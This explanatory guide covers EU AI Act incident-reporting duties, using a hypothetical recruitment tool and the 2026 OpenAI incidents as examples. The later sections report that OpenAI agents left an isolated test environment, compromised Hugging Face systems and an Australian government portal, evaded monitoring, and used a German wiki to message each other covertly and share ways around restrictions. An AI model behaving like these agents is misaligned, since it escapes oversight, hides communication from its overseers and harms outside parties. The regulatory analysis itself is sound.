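### Whose awareness starts the clock?

The time limits in Article 73 run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. On a literal reading, if the retailer's analyst discovers the fault on a Friday and the software company hears about it on Monday, the software company's 15 days began on Friday. This reading protects applicants, because a provider can't gain time by being slow to answer its customers.

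However, "where applicable" may refer only to cases in which the deployer itself must report. Paragraph 5 uses the same words for a deployer that submits a first report, and the European Commission's draft counts the provider's deadlines from the provider's own awareness. The literal reading is also odd because, if the retailer waited 16 days before calling, the software company would have missed its deadline before it knew anything was wrong.

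The narrower reading therefore seems more likely, but a provider should still count from the earlier date until the Commission or a court settles the question. This adds little burden if the provider's contracts require customers to report problems within a day.

The Act doesn't define awareness either. An unusual dip in a chart is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a serious incident has occurred. The companies should record when the first warning came, when they confirmed the harm and when they found a likely cause. If an authority later disputes the date they became aware, they can show what they knew at each point.

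### What must the deployer do?

Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. These duties apply even if nobody has been harmed.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In its draft, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. Under a limited exception, police and other law enforcement authorities do not have to disclose sensitive operational data.

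The authority will often hear about the same incident from both companies. This is useful because the retailer knows which applicants it rejected, while the software company knows what changed in the update and which other customers received it. The retailer can't assume that calling the software company is enough.

If the deployer can't reach the provider, the provider's duties under Article 73 apply to the deployer with the necessary adjustments. The draft treats a provider as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. The retailer would then have to file the report and investigate, although it may have no access to the model. It could preserve its own logs, describe the rankings and say whom it tried to contact, but it probably couldn't establish the cause. A deployer therefore has good reason to ask for a tested emergency number before signing the contract.

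### Monitoring after sale and corrective action

If deadlines depend on when a provider becomes aware of an incident, a provider could avoid triggering them by not looking for incidents. Article 72 addresses this by requiring post-market monitoring, in which the provider actively collects and analyses data on how its system performs throughout its lifetime. Some of the data comes from deployers, who must pass on relevant information from their own monitoring.

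For the CV tool, the software company could compare selection rates across all its customers after each update. A shop that gets one applicant a day with a career gap needs weeks to notice a fault, but 50 such shops together would supply 50 such applicants a day.

The provider must describe its monitoring in a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission was supposed to prescribe a template for this plan, but under the European Parliament and Council's amendments it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The requirements for Annex III systems begin to apply three months after that deadline, so a provider that waits for the template will have little time to build the data collection its plan describes.

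Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes with any deployer that reported the problem and inform the authorities.

This duty can begin before there is anything to report under Article 73. If the software company discovers that its stop button leaves queued rejections running, it has to correct the fault and warn its customers, even if no customer has needed the button yet and there has been no serious incident.

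### Does Article 73 already apply?

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the consolidated text of Article 113, which sets that date as the general rule and lists the exceptions. For high-risk systems, the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so it did not delay Articles 72 and 73, which are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* also lists monitoring and incident reporting as in force since 2 August.

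In practice, the reporting duty still applies to almost nobody. It covers providers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 6, which sets the criteria for high-risk systems, is in one of the postponed sections.

Article 111(2) is an even bigger obstacle because it exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. The exemption is from "this Regulation", which means the whole Act, including Article 73, except for the bans in Article 5. Every Annex III system now in use came onto the market before 2 December 2027, so its provider appears to have no enforceable duty to report before then. For AI in Annex I products, the date is 2 August 2028.

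An authority could reply that lawmakers chose to leave Article 73 out of the postponement, and that Annex III already describes the high-risk uses adequately. It could add that Chapter III has several starting dates, since its rules on assessment bodies have applied since August 2025. These arguments have some merit, but accepting them would require providers to report on systems that the Act does not yet classify as high-risk. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

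The retailer's duty as deployer to inform the provider and the authority has not started, because Article 26, like Article 20, is in a postponed section.

The exemption will also continue after 2027 for any tool whose design stays the same. Retraining the model to correct a fault might count as a significant change and end the exemption, so a provider could have a legal reason to prefer a small repair that works less well.

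Companies can practise before December 2027. The software company could write an internal Article 73 report for every fault that would qualify and record how long each report takes. If the first one takes three weeks, the company will find out before late reports have legal consequences.

Later, the penalty will depend partly on who supervises the provider. The AI Office can fine providers it supervises under the €15 million or 3% rule for breaching any applicable provision, even one that is not on the Act's main list of fines. Article 73 is not on that list, so for other providers the penalty for a late report depends largely on national law.

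### Are the guidance and the template final?

As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the European Commission has published final versions of its incident-reporting guidance and template. Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025. It published drafts of both on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. Its proposal for the Omnibus listed the guidance as still under preparation. Latham & Watkins had expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026.

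The draft is unfinished. Its example for medical devices is only an ellipsis in brackets, and a sentence on when to contact the bodies that assess products stops at a colon. The draft also lists machinery as a product covered by Article 73, but the Omnibus has since moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the article does not apply.

The draft template is titled "Incident report for serious incidents under the AI Act", according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. It has five sections, including administrative information and data on the system, according to Olarte Moure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. A company can prepare much of this information in advance, such as contact details, software versions and the system's intended purpose. It should keep the information in a form that is easy to copy, because the final template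 may differ.

### When the duty to report is narrower

If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider of an Annex III system, Article 73(9) limits the provider's AI Act reports to infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The European Commission's draft applies this to critical infrastructure and parts of finance. Suppose an electricity company uses AI to decide where to cut power during a shortage. If the system fails and blacks out a region, the company reports under the laws on critical infrastructure. The company also reports under the AI Act if the system uses a stand-in for household income and repeatedly cuts off poorer areas. For a bank, the draft's example is a model that uses postcodes and rejects applicants from mainly minority neighbourhoods.

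This leaves few cases under the two-day limit for infrastructure disruption, since the operators most likely to cause it will usually report it under another law. The draft also departs from the Act's wording. The test in Article 73(9) is whether the *provider* is subject to equivalent reporting duties, while the test in the draft is whether the system or its sector is. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model meets either test, but a software company that sells one to banks may not have a bank's reporting duties, so it should not assume that the narrower rule applies.

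Article 73(10) has a similar rule for AI in medical devices. If an AI system misses a tumour and the patient is harmed, the manufacturer reports under medical device law. If it misses tumours far more often in patients with dark skin, the manufacturer may also have to report a fundamental rights infringement under the AI Act, to an authority the member state has chosen for this purpose.

For lifts and toys, the provider may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and the law that governs the product. Article 73 does not cover cars or aircraft.

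### What other clocks can one event start?

The other laws mostly concern personal data, security or essential services, and their first deadlines are hours rather than days. The European Commission's draft lists several of them, and the Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page covers the newest, which has required reports since 11 September 2026.

| Law | Who reports, and what | To whom | How soon |
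|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation that decides how personal data is used reports a personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely. | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours after awareness for the authority, and without undue delay for the people |
| NIS2 Directive (cybersecurity in important sectors) | Essential and important entities report significant incidents. | National cybersecurity response team or competent authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report within a month of the notification |
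| DORA (digital resilience in finance) | Financial firms report major IT incidents. | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major and at most 24 hours after awareness, an update within 72 hours of the first report, and a final report within a month of the update |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. | National cybersecurity response team, through an EU platform | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report 14 days after a fix is available (vulnerabilities) or within a month (incidents) |
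| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Critical entities report significant disruption of essential services. | Competent authority | 24 hours |

A biased ranking that involves no data leak or intrusion triggers none of these reporting deadlines. When an event triggers several, the team should work to the earliest one and reuse the facts in later reports.

#### The single reporting portal

No single portal accepts all these reports yet. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs a platform that handles only reports under the Cyber Resilience Act.

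In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed a shared entry point, also run by ENISA, for reports under several laws, including the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA. The proposal would extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require reports only for high-risk breaches. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* noted in August 2026 that the GDPR and NIS2 changes were still under negotiation. The Council agreed its position in October but has yet to settle a text with Parliament.

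The proposed portal would not cover Article 73 reports, so the software company would probably still have to report a serious AI incident separately even if the proposal becomes law.

### One event, day by day

Suppose it is March 2028, and the retailer uses a recruitment agent that the software company first sold that January. An update on Friday evening causes the agent to reject everyone with a career gap, most of them women. The update also causes it to attach a file to each rejection containing other applicants' names and the reasons for their gaps, some of which are medical.

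The file causes a personal data breach. The rejections may be a serious incident because they may infringe discrimination law. Under the GDPR, the retailer is responsible for the applicants' data, and the software company handles it on the retailer's behalf.

| When | What happens | Who must hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | An applicant phones about the file. The recruiter confirms the leak and stops the agent. | The retailer has until Thursday at 09:00 to notify the data protection authority. |
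| Monday, 10:00 | The retailer tells the software company and the market surveillance authority that the agent presents a risk. | If the incident is significant and NIS2 covers the software company, its early warning is due on Tuesday at 10:00. |
| Tuesday, 14:00 | The HR analyst finds that none of the weekend's 120 applicants with career gaps reached a shortlist. Normally about 24 would. | The retailer tells the software company at once, then the market surveillance authority, by Wednesday at 14:00 under the draft guidance. |
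| Wednesday | Engineers compare the two versions and confirm that the update caused the rejections. | The software company sends the market surveillance authority an incomplete first report the same day. |
| Thursday morning | The 72-hour deadlines expire. | By now the retailer has notified the data protection authority and warned the people whose medical details leaked. The software company's NIS2 notification is due at 10:00. |
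| Thursday, 15:00 | The software company finds the same fault at customers in two other countries. | If this is a widespread infringement, reports in all three countries are due by Saturday. |
| Wednesday, week 2 | Seven days have passed since the first report. | The market surveillance authority must have taken appropriate measures. |
| Tuesday, week 3 | Fifteen days have passed since the first phone call. | This would have been the last day for an ordinary Article 73 report. |
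| End of week 5 | A month has passed since the NIS2 notification. | The software company's final NIS2 report is due. |

The 15-day limit hardly matters here, because the engineers find the cause on Wednesday. If the software company had not answered Tuesday's message by Wednesday at 14:00, the retailer would have had to make the Article 73 report itself.

Five or six reports about the same weekend can easily contradict each other. The data protection authority might read that the leak affected 120 people, while the market surveillance authority reads that it affected 24, because one author counted everyone rejected and another left out those who would have been rejected anyway. The Omnibus lets bodies that protect fundamental rights request documents from the market surveillance authority, so someone may well compare the figures. The incident lead should keep one dated list of facts, and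 every report should use it.

### Telling customers and affected people

Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the people an AI system has harmed. Under the GDPR, the retailer must warn applicants whose medical details leaked, but it need not tell them in that warning that the agent may have wrongly rejected them. Without the leak, the applicants might never have heard about the fault.

ISO/IEC 42001 partly fills this gap. Under its controls on incidents and outside reports, an organisation should have a plan for telling a system's users about incidents and a way for outsiders to report harm. The guidance suggests establishing which incidents the organisation must communicate, how soon, to which authorities and in what detail. The software company's users are customers such as the retailer. Rejected applicants are interested parties rather than users, so the retailer largely decides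 what to tell them beyond what the law requires.

The plan should include deadlines, since the standard sets none. The software company could promise to warn every customer within 24 hours of confirming a fault that changes rankings, even before it knows the cause. The warning should name the affected versions and dates so customers can find the decisions they need to check.

The retailer should write to applicants as soon as it can offer them something useful, such as a new decision by a person. In the March example, it would be better to send the leak warning first than to wait until recruiters have reread 120 applications. The warning can say that the retailer is also reviewing the rejection and give a date by which the applicant will hear the result.

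## What have the first incident reports by AI developers shown?

OpenAI's experience in 2026 showed that outsiders can notice an AI developer's incident before the developer does, and that the way the developer classifies an event can delay news of it. The company's reports to the AI Office on two incidents tested a reporting duty for the most capable AI models. That duty is separate from Article 73, which covers high-risk systems such as the CV-screening tool.

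### The duty in Article 55

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with **systemic risk**, roughly the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Under Article 55(1)(c), as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these providers must track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate.

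Article 55 sets no number of days. The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act:

| Serious incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

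The Code's reporting deadlines resemble those in Article 73, except that Article 73 has no category for cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code, the provider then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It keeps the records for at least five years.

The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, but its template for Article 73 reports is still a draft. The initial report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, the provider's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The provider can submit a root cause analysis later, along with any related patterns, such as near misses. According to act legal, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

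The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the maximum fine is the same as for high-risk systems and that the Commission can also fine a provider for supplying incomplete information.

### The two cases

In July 2026, OpenAI models left an isolated test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Separately, OpenAI agents used DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers, to pass messages to one another.

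| | Hugging Face | DSEwiki |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 10 to 13 July | About two months from late May |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, which announced a breach on 16 July | Apparently the wiki's moderators, who began deleting pages in June |
| When OpenAI knew | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | Weeks before September; OpenAI gave no date |
| Who made it public | OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July | Outside researchers on 4 September; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
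| Report to the AI Office | Sent, date unclear | Sent, date withheld; the Commission confirmed it on 7 September |

Most of the Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity and begun its own investigation by the time OpenAI contacted the company about OpenAI's models. OpenAI had written to Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Three days later, the two companies compared findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

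OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not grasp the significance of this. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's August technical report. After an outage in early July, the company made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. It now accepts that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but that nobody had applied such monitoring to these tests.

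The software developer Simon Willison dates the agents' first posts on the wiki to 24 May. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), counts of the agents' edits range from about 15,000 to 18,000, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

It is less certain when OpenAI found out. The Next Web concluded that none of the monitoring in place had caught the agents. But *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which led the researchers to infer that its staff had noticed and intervened. Unnamed employees also told Reuters that they had known for weeks. These last two accounts suggest that OpenAI knew well before the public did, but they don't establish how long before.

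Because the date is missing, nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission can work out the deadline for the wiki report or judge whether it was late. If the Code's five-day limit runs from when a provider learns that its model was involved, OpenAI's deadline for Hugging Face was 25 July. When the Commission confirmed the wiki report, its spokesperson said only that such reports are "not just a tick-box" (Reuters, *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, 2026).

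### Research finding or security incident?

OpenAI did not at first treat the wiki episode as a security incident. Its statement of 5 September called the episode misalignment, meaning that a model behaved in ways its developers did not intend, and compared it to examples OpenAI had already shared. *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure* (Paganini, 2026) explains that OpenAI usually wrote up such behaviour in research papers and in the documents that accompany its models. The journalists' description, "research finding", fits this account. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident because a third party had suffered harm.

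The two classifications led to very different disclosure times. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach one day after making the connection, but took weeks to confirm the wiki episode and did so only after Reuters and the researchers had made it public.

Classification may not fully explain the delay. Reuters' sources said executives kept the wiki episode quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face, and pressed employees not to discuss it. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Either way, the category had no deadline, which made it easier to wait.

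OpenAI's distinction makes some sense, since nothing was stolen from the wiki and nobody has shown measurable harm. But the wiki belonged to someone else, and its moderators had to remove thousands of unwanted posts. The agents also shared ways of evading OpenAI's restrictions, which was useful information for anyone responsible for preventing another incident.

The law has a similar gap. The Code's deadlines depend on the type of harm, so The Next Web found no obvious reporting deadline for a model that misbehaves without concrete consequences. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", and that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require one.

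US state laws set a higher threshold. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share one definition of a reportable incident. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and the fourth requires deception by the model and a materially increased risk of catastrophe. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach did not qualify.

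GovAI, a research organisation, recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. This could give authorities too many reports to handle and leave developers doing paperwork in the first days of an incident. To address this, Arnold and Llerena reasonably suggest asking for a simple notice first and the details after the developer has dealt with the problem.

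On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose model misalignment. It comes with six reports on cases from the previous six months. This is an improvement, but the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market or put into service from the AI Act. Lawyers disagree about whether this exemption removes the duty to report what happened at Hugging Face.

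Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules because the evaluation was internal and the model was unreleased, while Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market. The lawyer Zhang Ying reaches a similar conclusion from the Act's definitions in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026). The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and a "provider" is someone who places a model on the market. This argument is hard to rebut for a model that never leaves the company, because it does not depend on Article 2(8).

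One reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's systems were real. That provision seems to have been written for planned tests, so it fits an escaped model awkwardly. Still, it would be strange if a developer had fewer duties after losing control of a test than after planning one in the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment.

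The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume a model is exempt because it stays in-house. But Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objected that a case-by-case approach does not give companies legal certainty. He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad.

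The dispute may not need to be resolved for this incident. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, but a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) described that model in August as released. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, an exemption for testing before release would not cover it. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That would be the case if an incident involved only models the developer never meant to release.

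Even if the Act covers the model, the event must also be a "serious incident". *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the breach arguably caused none of the four harms in the Act's definition. Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

No court appears to have decided either question. OpenAI reported both incidents anyway, so the dispute matters most for a developer that would rather not report an incident, and for whether the AI Office could fine that developer.

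### What has the Commission asked for?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies. In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. Anthropic was included because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

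In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December it had apparently announced no findings or fines.

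These questions are sensible, because a developer's own report covers what the developer chose to examine. OpenAI let researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face breach. But Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms, limited the review to roughly the week of the breach, and gave the researchers only a few days in its offices. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, wants the AI Office to get access to models and evaluate them itself instead of relying on companies' reports.

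### Which lessons carry over to ordinary deployers?

Article 55, the Code's deadlines and the Commission's template do not apply to a retailer that uses a recruitment agent built on OpenAI's model, because the retailer is not the model's provider. The retailer also cannot rely on the testing exemption once it uses the agent on real applicants. Its agent is much more likely to rank applicants unfairly than to break into another company, so the retailer should not copy OpenAI's security measures wholesale.

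The failures in handling the two incidents are more familiar, and a deployer can guard against them:

- **Send every report to one place.** At the retailer, the equivalent of a "research finding" might be a software ticket marked "odd rankings". The incident lead should see every case in which the tool did something it was not supposed to do, and decide within a day whether it is an incident. The IT department shouldn't be able to settle this by choosing a category.
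- **Consider your own system as a possible cause.** OpenAI first approached Hugging Face as a possible victim. If the retailer reads that another customer's rankings have gone wrong, it should check its own that day.
- **Read reports from outsiders.** The wiki's moderators apparently saw the problem first, as a rejected applicant might.
- **Pause when in doubt.** OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The retailer can apply the same rule to its hold on rejections.
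- **Tell the people affected before the investigation is complete.** After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for health statistics, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta report. It later apologised for not sharing preliminary findings sooner.

Article 55 requires the developer to report to the AI Office, but not to warn companies that use its model. If the retailer's software supplier depends on such a model, the contract terms on who must warn whom should therefore cover the model's developer too.
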